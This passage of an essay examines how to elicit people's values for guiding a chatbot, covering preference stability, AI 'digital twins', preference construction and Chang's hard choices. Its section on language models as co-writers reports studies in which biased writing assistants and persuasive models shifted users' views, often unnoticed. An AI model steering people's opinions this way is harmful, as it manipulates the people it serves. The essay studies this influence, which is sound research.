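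Repeated answers are open to the same doubt. The 11% figure assumes that everyone has a view and errs equally often, but 20% of people would also change their answer if 60% never wavered and the other 40% tossed a coin. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (2017) describes both a measurement error model of unstable answers and the political scientist Philip Converse's theory of "nonattitudes", which holds that many respondents have no real opinion to report. The dispute between them was unresolved, partly because earlier studies had interviewed each person only three times, too few to test how well the models fit. Ten answers per person would separate them better. If everyone errs 11% of the time, most people will give the same answer at least eight times out of ten, whereas if some people are tossing a coin, their answers will split close to evenly and everyone else's will never change.

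### Repeated kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding those who had answered less than half of the questions.

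In one hard pair from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports one elderly relative and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, supports nobody and has waited three. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time. On average, each participant gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. The figures for the other two hard pairs were 85.8% and 87.9%, and for the three easy pairs at least 99%. These numbers look better than those for political surveys because they measure something different. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time, close to the rate Jenke and King report.

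Few of the changes were misclicks. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They don't seem to have been rushing either. On the pair above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they made it.

Stability did depend on how close the decision was. The researchers used all of a participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, and used these weights to calculate a score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable her choice between them was. The measurement model predicts this, because a small random error can flip a close decision but not an easy one.

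But the model fits some participants better than others. On the hard pairs, individual stability ranged from 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses, to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If everyone had the same error rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 11 points, depending on how many times they saw the pair. So participants did differ, and the error model may be right about some of them and the coin-tossing model about others. A participant who splits evenly may also be indifferent, in which case her changing choices are consistent with a settled view, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

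They also trained a statistical model on each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. The gap is small partly because a single session of 60 choices is too little to recover a person's rule perfectly. Even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule reached only about 88%. Real participants' agreement with themselves was a little less than halfway between the 74% for different people and the 88% for a perfectly consistent person.

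Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Two-thirds of those who had passed the attention checks had dropped out by the third session, and the people who stayed may have been more careful. Models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that some participants' values changed, since random error alone would not grow with time.

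In a study by Keswani and colleagues, about half of the participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An accurate target should reflect the change only if people had worked out what mattered to them, but tiredness produces the same choices. The study concludes that researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

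### Three things a record can match

Asking people for their reasons shows that "the value a person holds" is ambiguous. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, one participant had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter. When comparing two particular patients, the participant got "caught up" in the hours anyway, then explained that they seemed to indicate quality of life after the transplant. A record of the participant's values would include working hours if it was based on what guided this choice, but not if it was based on the earlier statement. If the participant thought about it longer, the best record might mention only quality of life.

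What people say now is the easiest of these to match. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI system should behave, from people in 75 countries. The answers averaged 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered claims. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Two human coders agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed (a kappa of 0.49). So a target can misrepresent people even if it is meant only to record what they just said.

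The values that guide people's conduct are harder to capture than the values they state, and a long interview may not help. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then predicted their answers and choices. The interviews greatly improved predictions of survey answers, but not of what people did in economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.27 using only demographic facts, 0.29 using interviews and surveys, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake.

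People may not want a chatbot to act as they do, so organisers may care more about what people would endorse on reflection, but that is the hardest of the three to check. The nearest test is whether people recognise their own values in what was recorded. Hegemann and colleagues' questionnaire separates whether a system seems to understand what matters to a user from whether its actions reflect it. They built it from 607 people's ratings of scenarios and confirmed its structure with another 259. But it measures perceptions, and people can recognise themselves in a description that would suit almost anyone. A stricter test would mix a participant's record with strangers' records and ask her to pick out her own. Even if she could, she might reject that record after hearing a good opposing argument, and it may be unclear whether the record was wrong or the argument changed her mind.

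### Predictions in place of participants

If accuracy is all that matters, it makes no difference how organisers obtain the record, and a good prediction can replace the participant. When 11% of answers are wrong, a model that identified people's views correctly 95% of the time would even be more accurate than asking them once.

The 2024 simulations made this seem feasible. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives the well-known result that the simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given a participant's interview and other survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of the answers it had not seen. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers, so the model was 92% as accurate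 as they were.

The ratio makes the simulations look better than they are because many survey questions have a popular answer. Giving everyone the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, for a ratio of 75%. A more informative measure is that the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and the participants' own consistency. A model could also be more accurate than participants are consistent. In the yes/no example, people agree with themselves 80% of the time, but a model that knew their real views would match 89% of their answers, because only their answers would contain errors, not the model's.

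In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with much worse results. They used an existing set of digital twins, each based on one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with their twin's. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the two columns below are not on the same scale.

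| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: share of survey answers matched | Peng and colleagues: average closeness to the person's answer (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |

In the second study, the 500 answers added almost nothing to 14 demographic facts. They helped somewhat more in predicting who would score higher than others, but the average correlation between twins and the people they modeled was only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone.

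One likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' test questions were closer to the data. They had removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a set of tests published by the survey company Verasight. Their simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, as a survey company, has an interest in this result, but the result agrees with the academic one. How a chatbot should advise a pregnant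 girl is a new question for most people, so organisers should expect twins to do badly on it.

A value target may need only the distribution of views, which is easier to predict than each person's answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that used no individual interviews. On questions withheld from surveys of a kind the system had trained on, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would require changing 5.6%, so the system's gain is about one percentage point. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested did poorly even on averages, missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the same error as polling ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because most of the error is systematic.

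### The objection from authorisation

Better models may remove these errors, but someone whose answers are predicted still won't have authorised anything. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has experimented with AI respondents but does not use them in its reports. It accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but maintains that a core point of polling is to ask real people.

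The participants in the 2024 simulations, for example, agreed to the use of their data for academic research only. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and the team says it will not use the interviews or the simulations built from them commercially. If someone broke that promise and trained a chatbot on the simulated answers, the answers would be just as accurate, but the participants would have been wronged. Park and colleagues say that their findings do not establish that simulations "can, or should, replace human observations".

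A defender of accuracy can reply that permission concerns how organisers may use a record, not whether the record is true. Doctors treating an unconscious patient try to work out what she would have wanted, and a good guess is better than a bad one. Both points are correct, but doctors guess because the patient can't answer. If she is awake, they ask her, even when her husband could predict what she will say.

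The defender can also ask people for permission to predict their answers. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system for paid survey workers in which a worker's twin answers a question only if its confidence is above 75%, and otherwise passes the question to the worker. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. An error of that size can turn a neutral answer into mild agreement, and the confidence threshold, rather than the worker, determines which questions the worker sees. Someone could reasonably accept this for a survey about shopping and refuse it for one about abortion. Even if she accepts, she has given permission for a method, which is less than endorsing the value it attributes to her.

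Replacing participants with predictions also faces an objection that does not depend on authorisation. Keswani and colleagues trained models of individual participants on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable participants, the models' errors increased with time in three of four tests. Organisers who relied on predictions would therefore have to keep asking people for their views to check that the predictions were still right. Someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to use fewer participants, but not to do without them.

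### What accuracy protects

Accuracy gives critics a way to show that a target is wrong. Two people with opposite views on abortion could repeat the questions, compare interview formats and agree about where a record fails, although they would never agree about which values are wise. They could also find out whether the record is less accurate for some groups than for others. When Park and colleagues made predictions from demographic facts alone, their accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups they predicted best and worst. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the difference to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistent the groups were with themselves. A developer who claimed only that participants were satisfied could miss this kind of error.

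The accuracy standard also protects people from an interviewer who misstates their values. The Christian participant in the moral graph trial approved a card that did not match what she had said. If approval were enough, the organisers could cite hers to defend the card. Under the accuracy standard, she can object that the card misstates what she believed, even though she approved it after a long conversation with a fluent and patient chatbot. Her first answer, written before the chatbot had responded to her, is the best evidence for that objection. Organisers who care about accuracy should keep such answers and compare the finished cards with them.

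## How asking changes the answer

A record can match an earlier value only if the person had one, and psychologists have argued for decades that people often form a preference while answering. Much of their early evidence came from gambles. Gambles are very different from abortion advice, but they allow a clean test because a person can express the same preference by choosing between bets or by pricing them.

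### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, which is what a player would win on average over many rounds. One pair was:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95)
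- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94)

About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the P bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they now asked more for the $ bet. When they had chosen the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet only 6% of the time.

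That experiment involved no real money, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student chose from every pair three times and was reminded of the earlier choices before the last one, which was binding. The experimenter also explained at length why it was in the students' interest to state an honest price. Students who had chosen the P bet still asked more for the $ bet 56% of the time, while those who had chosen the $ bet asked more for the P bet 11% of the time.

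Random error does not explain this well. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a later version at a Las Vegas casino, where people chose the two bets in one pair about equally often, but 88% of the prices favoured the $ bet. Random errors cannot reverse a majority, so if they were the explanation, most of these people must have preferred the $ bet, and their choices could split evenly only if they were no better than coin tosses. But the students in the first experiment had rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and those who reversed felt as strongly as those who didn't.

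The better explanation is that people attend to different things when answering the two questions. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing has no such starting point, so she gives more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic and others generalised this into the compatibility hypothesis, which holds that people give more weight to a feature expressed in the same units as the answer. The hypothesis predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money, and replacing cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners reduced the reversal rate from 41% to 24%.

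Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, found that circular preferences, in which each option beats the next, accounted for about 10% of the reversals. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Most often, people overpriced the $ bet, meaning that they would rather have had the price they stated than the bet itself. The same pattern appeared without gambling. Participants preferred $1,600 in a year and a half to $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the $2,500 75% of the time.

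Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. Grether and Plott considered thirteen possible objections and still found reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh financial penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to give consistent answers, but that doesn't show that they held the final preference all along. They also face no such penalties when asked what a chatbot should tell a pregnant girl.

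Developers can elicit values in different formats. OpenAI had participants rank four complete answers in one project and rate separate criteria in another. A participant might rank a warm but vague answer first, yet rate factual detail above warmth. A developer who used only one format would not learn that the other would have led to a different target.

### The three umpires

Slovic opens his review with a passage from Tversky and Thaler (1990) comparing three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which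 represents the view that people commonly construct values during elicitation. Tversky and Thaler think the research fits the third view best.

The experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that people simply know what they prefer than against the comparison with body temperature, which underlies the accuracy standard. A defender of that comparison can say that choosing and pricing are like two thermometers with different faults. Schwarz (1994) describes the resulting stalemate in survey research. Researchers who believe that respondents have true preferences take the influence of context as a sign that the method needs repair, while those who believe that respondents construct preferences see it as a normal feature of human judgement.

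Researchers could help resolve this disagreement, which more demonstrations that context matters won't end, by removing the known faults from different methods and checking whether the results converge, as the readings of two repaired thermometers would. If well-designed methods still give different answers, the defender has to say which is closer to the truth and how anyone could tell.

The constructive view does not imply that answers are arbitrary. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict the direction of the reversals because people cared about both the money and the odds, and the format affected how much weight they gave each. Likewise, a participant may care for years about a girl's safety, faith and freedom to decide before anyone asks the participant to turn these concerns into a rule for a chatbot.

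### Architects and a building code

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, apply the constructive view to contingent valuation, a survey method that puts a monetary value on things without a market price, such as a clean lake. In a typical survey, people state how much they would be willing to pay to protect the lake. Gregory and colleagues argue that people often have strong values about such things but not in monetary terms, so they construct the monetary value while answering the survey.

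Their best illustration is an earlier study in which people judged how serious a loss to society it was when someone died from each of 34 causes. One group rated each death as a multiple of a $1,000,000 loss, and another as a multiple of a $10,000 loss. If people had a monetary value in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger. But the average multiplier for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. Across all the causes, the two groups' average multipliers had a correlation of 0.94.

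Both groups largely agreed on which deaths were worse, and by what ratio, but their dollar amounts came from the comparison they happened to receive. An accurate record of their values could therefore include the ranking but not the amounts. The same may be true of values cards. A participant may have firm convictions about abortion without having a list of things to attend to when advising someone, so the interview may influence the list more than it influences the convictions.

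Gregory and colleagues report several signs of this mismatch in environmental surveys. Toronto residents were willing to pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area as in all the lakes of Ontario. In another study, 35% of respondents refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said zero, though they reported elsewhere that they valued it strongly. People also said they would pay less for cleaner air than for goods such as a better camera, but chose cleaner air when asked to pick between them.

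They conclude that survey designers should work as architects, helping people construct "a defensible expression of value", and not as archaeologists uncovering something already there. Because there is no true monetary value to compare the answers with, designers have to defend the process that produced them. Their criteria include helping people consider every aspect of a good that matters to them, since people who must give a single overall figure tend to neglect some. A survey should also avoid questions that many people refuse to answer and exclude considerations irrelevant to the decision.

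Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" that identifies common faults in how people construct preferences and gives guidelines to reduce them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite one of these faults, in which people solve the wrong problem because the options or objectives they consider are not the ones they would find most important on reflection. A participant who spends her interview deciding how kindly a chatbot should speak may be solving the wrong problem if, on reflection, she would care more about whether it keeps the conversation private. The obvious remedy is to help her list what matters to her before asking her to weigh anything.

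At least one small study has tested the code in practice. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the valuation tasks, practise on a familiar decision, and then turn to the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats used it, and their answers seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting them until they are equally good. Two managers are too few to show that the procedure works in general.

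Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, people may be willing to pay more to repair a damaged habitat if a chemical company they detest caused the damage. A researcher predicting a public vote should let that resentment affect the answers, because it will also affect the vote. But if the law makes the source of the damage irrelevant to the habitat's value, a survey designed to set that value should keep the resentment out.

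A developer who wants to know which answers users will complain about is making a prediction, and the complaints will eventually show whether it was right. Eliciting principles for a chatbot is closer to design, because no later event will show whether the principles were right. Standards of legitimacy can rule out a careless elicitation process, but two careful processes could both meet those standards and still lead the same person to different principles.

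### Preferences that people bring with them

Itamar Simonson, a consumer behaviour researcher who had demonstrated many context effects, argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that experiments exaggerate how much people construct their preferences. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which they bring to a choice rather than form in response to its context. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a comment in the same journal issue, agrees that inherent preferences are everywhere and strongly affect what people choose. It proposes studying where they come from, how they slowly change, and how they interact with constructed ones.

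The way researchers select their examples supports Simonson. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the expected values of their bets, so neither was clearly better and a small change in attention could change which one people preferred. Few people would reverse a preference for a bet that had both better odds and a bigger prize. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study also changed their answers mostly on the hard pairs. An experiment made up only of hard cases is weak evidence of how often people construct their answers in ordinary life. But it may still be a good guide to elicitation, because organisers ask the public about a chatbot's conduct where the right answer is unclear.

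Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar domain and develop stable ones as they gain experience. They tested this with annoying noises, because people were unlikely to have settled preferences about them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned for enduring them. Their first study divided 84 students into four groups. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. The other two groups chose which noises to hear. One of these faced trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points, while the other always had an option that was better in one respect and equal in the rest. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair.

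The students who had faced trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest. Later studies found that making a choice, and choosing repeatedly, also increased stability. This supports Simonson's claim that people bring preferences to many decisions, but it also makes stability, a common test of accuracy, less reliable. The students' preferences for noises were stable by the end of a session, although they had probably not existed at the start. Likewise, a value that a person repeats in a second interview may have been formed during the first.

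The accuracy standard's best defence against this problem is to treat inherent preferences as dispositions, as the comment on Simonson does. Someone who has never eaten a mango may be disposed to like it, and her first taste reveals that disposition without creating it. A participant who has never thought about chatbots could likewise be disposed to care most that the girl hears from someone who has faced the same decision. Her record would be accurate if it captured that disposition, even if she had no stored opinion. But people are also disposed to accept suggestions, so an answer reveals something about the participant, and not just about her interviewer, only if she would have reached it through a reasonable range of other conversations.

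### Whether choosing changes what people prefer

Participants in an elicitation also choose between cards, rank answers and endorse summaries, and these acts may change their preferences. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

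Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings could move apart without any change in preference. Suppose a participant rates two principles for a chatbot at 6 out of 10, but her settled views are 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other, and errors hid the difference. She then chooses between them and picks the one she really prefers 80% of the time. If her second ratings are correct on average, the chosen principle will be a point ahead in those cases and a point behind in the other 20%. The expected gap is

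0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points

The person's choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed. Because those ratings showed no gap, a researcher would wrongly conclude that choosing had changed the person's mind.

To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. Their ratings of the items they later chose and rejected still moved apart, even though they had not yet made a choice. This meant that decades of experiments had overstated the effect of choices on preferences or had not established it, though it did not rule out such an effect.

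Researchers later designed experiments to avoid this problem. Many compared people who chose after the first rating and before the second with people who chose after both, and counted only the difference between the groups as an effect of choosing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the problem in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations they believed were flashing on a screen too fast to see. The screen had shown no destinations, so the choices could not reveal an existing preference. People still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice for them.

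So the effect appears to be real, though Chen and Risen were right that the older method could not establish it. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), treats elicitation as an intervention in people's preferences. They note that such changes occur most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. This matters for results such as the 95% of moral graph participants who said their card represented them well. A participant with no firm view may later feel closer to a draft card partly because she approved it. The effect is probably too small to account for most of the 95%, but organisers could check by asking some participants about a card before they have approved anything.

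### Language models as co-writers and interviewers

A printed questionnaire can influence people only through its fixed wording, whereas a language model can respond to each participant and suggest words for what she seems to mean. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an early experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and their views also moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

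The survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment could not show how long the change lasted. The participants might also have been reluctant to contradict what they had just written. But the result was worrying because the assistant only suggested how to continue their sentences, without arguing, and many participants did not notice that it favored one side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, extended this to political topics such as the death penalty in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and they moved further than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not noticeably reduce the assistant's influence. An organiser therefore can't assume that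 telling participants to watch for leading suggestions will protect them.

The best evidence on how long opinion changes last comes from experiments in which models openly tried to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much nearly 77,000 people in Britain agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. For the models tested in both formats, conversations were roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

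More than half of the effect had therefore faded, which suggests that many people had not made the new opinion their own. The remaining effect is harder to interpret, because an opinion can persist whether people learned a good argument for it or kept the conclusion and forgot where it came from.

None of these models was interviewing people to find out what they think. An interviewer that isn't told to persuade will probably have less influence than a model that is. But participants may also be less guarded with it, and its influence would be harder to notice than that of an argument. The chatbot may have influenced the Christian participant in this way when she echoed its suggestion about consulting the Bible.

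### Four things an interview may do

Suppose again that a participant ends her interview by saying that the girl should hear from someone who has faced the same decision. The interview may have retrieved a value she already held, in which case she would have said much the same to a friend a month earlier.

The interview may instead have clarified a value she already held. Perhaps she began by saying that nobody should lecture the girl, and only worked out during the conversation that she objects to advice from people who have never been in the girl's position. The final wording is new to her, but it explains how she has long advised her friends, and any competent interviewer could have helped her find it.

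If the interview constructed the value, her earlier concerns did not determine a single answer. She cared about the girl's loneliness, safety and freedom, and these concerns could support several principles. She settled on one because of what the questions brought to mind, and an equally fair conversation could have led her to a different one.

An interviewer implants a value when the interviewer supplies its content and the participant goes along with it. For example, a chatbot might be the first to mention someone who had faced the same decision as the participant, and she might agree because the idea sounds wise. She could later sincerely remember the idea as her own.

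The participant might describe all four experiences the same way, saying that the interview helped her see what really matters to her. Satisfaction surveys therefore cannot distinguish them, but an experiment could, at least for groups of people.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers would start by asking participants for an open answer about the girl and abortion, how strongly they hold it, and what they think about related matters, such as how they last advised a friend in trouble. They would then randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

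- an interviewer that leans towards involving the girl's family
- an interviewer that leans towards her deciding alone
- a balanced interviewer that begins by asking about the participant's own experience
- a balanced interviewer that begins by asking about a person she admires
- no interview

Six weeks later, a new interviewer who had not seen the earlier answers or cards would interview everyone again. Independent judges would compare the values from both interviews without knowing which group each person had been in.

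| What the interview did | Answers beforehand | Interviewer's leaning | Balanced opening question | Retest six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a value | The open answer already states it | No effect | No effect | Same value |
| Clarified a value | The open answer is vague, but related answers predict the value | No effect | No effect | Same value, which people without a first interview state less clearly |
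| Constructed a value | Related answers leave several values open | May affect the result | Affects which value people reach | Same value if it has settled, otherwise often a different one |
| Implanted a value | They predict the value poorly and may conflict with it | Moves values towards the interviewer's position | Little effect | Partial or full return to the earlier view, unless the new value has taken hold |

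Detecting construction requires the two balanced interviewers. If people reach different values depending on whether they first thought about their own experience or about someone they admire, the starting point affected their values even though nobody pushed them towards a conclusion. If the leaning interviewers produce a much larger difference, in the direction of their leanings, the excess is evidence of implanting.

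Suppose 60% of the people with the family-leaning interviewer end up with a value about consulting parents, against 40% with the interviewer that leans the other way. At least 20% of participants would have reached a different result with the other interviewer. If the gap has narrowed to 8 points at the retest, 12 of the 20 points were temporary. The remaining 8 could come from lasting effects of suggestion or from reasons that people considered and accepted. To learn more, the researchers could tell participants how their interviewer leaned and ask whether they still stood by the value. They should explain the lean to everyone at the end anyway, and exclude the cards from the leaning interviews from any real target.

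The experiment would need more people than the moral graph trial had. When support is near 50%, it would take about 390 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Five groups would therefore need nearly 2,000 people, or about 2,900 if a third drop out before the retest. With the trial's 500 participants, each group would have 100 people, and the experiment would be likely to detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

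Asking people for their views beforehand could also change the result, because an open question about abortion advice may be what first leads someone to form a view. Researchers could test this by skipping the step for a random half of each group. If both halves reached the same mix of values, the earlier questions probably had little effect. Otherwise, even the careful first answer that organisers keep as a standard of accuracy would partly be a product of asking.

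The results would describe groups, so they could not show which of the four things had happened to a particular woman. They would also miss some cases of construction. If small accidents of conversation led some people to one value and an equal number to the other, the groups would look alike and the answers would seem hard to predict. A second interview would reveal these accidents only if the value formed in the first had not yet settled.

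## Hard choices and the argument that values are partly made

In her theory of hard choices, Ruth Chang argues that a rational, well-informed person can run out of reasons before she reaches an answer, and that what she does next can give her a reason that did not exist before. If Chang is right, some answers in an elicitation do not report a value the person already held, even though nobody has made a mistake. That would count against a possible defense of accuracy, that people in the experiments make up answers only because they are tired, hurried or short of information, and would find that their values had already settled the question if they thought for long enough.

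### Two careers

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers someone who has to decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Law offers financial security, philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and she can't say that either would be better for her overall. It is tempting to conclude that the two careers are equally good. Chang's small-improvement argument tries to rule that out:

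1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for her than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary would be better than the same career without it.
3. Even with the higher salary, the legal career would not be better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
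5. So the legal career is not better than, worse than or equal to the philosophical one.

No set of scores can satisfy the first three premises. If neither career scores higher than the other, both must have the same score, say 70. A raise that lifts law to 71 puts it ahead of philosophy, which contradicts the third premise. The reasoning is hard to fault as long as every step concerns the same thing, here how good the career would be for her, so critics must dispute the first or third premise. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgements, though this doesn't show that the judgements are right.

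Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, parity. When one option is better than another, the difference between them has a size and favours one side. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is more than zero but favours neither. She thinks this can happen when options are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like two essays that both deserve a B, one original but undeveloped and the other thorough but derivative.

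### Explanations that Chang rejects

Chang argues that a choice can be hard even when the person isn't missing any information, though ignorance is the most natural explanation. If all that matters is whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now, you can try both. You may still find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream may improve the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet.

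Careers are different, because nobody can sample both lives. Chang argues that people need only practical certainty, which is as much confidence as the stakes require. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a parked car. She thinks people can reach practical certainty that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. This half of her reply is weaker, because the stakes in choosing a career are high, and someone who feels sure that neither life would be better may just be bad at picturing them.

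Another explanation is that security and excitement have no common unit, but we can often rank things without one. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie does. A more radical explanation is that we cannot compare the careers at all. Chang objects that we would then have no basis for choosing rationally between them, yet people make such choices as part of a rational life. Laitinen and Sahlgren's *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* describes another of her arguments, about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. We must be able to compare Michelangelo with composers, because he was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer.

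Perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and it is neither true nor false that law would be better for her. Chang answers that vagueness would make the choice too easy. We may draw a vague boundary wherever we like, so she could flip a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang makes the same point about uncertainty and incomparability, and says that we may never flip a coin between options on a par. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees. A choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can be hard in the same way, yet flipping a coin seems entirely appropriate. The example weakens Chang's case against vagueness, since we may dislike flipping a coin over a career only because so much is at stake.

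### How a commitment could create a reason

The would-be lawyer or philosopher still has to choose. So far she has only what Chang calls given reasons, which come from facts about the careers or from her own desires. She can now commit to a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, by putting herself behind it. The excitement was already a reason to choose philosophy, but her commitment also makes it a will-based reason, one that exists because of her act of will. This added reason may make philosophy the career she has most reason to pursue. Someone else with the same options could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer.

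Or she can drift, for example by taking the legal job because it is the easiest option or would please her parents, without putting herself behind either consideration. Drifting is not irrational, because it doesn't go against her given reasons, but it doesn't give her a new one.

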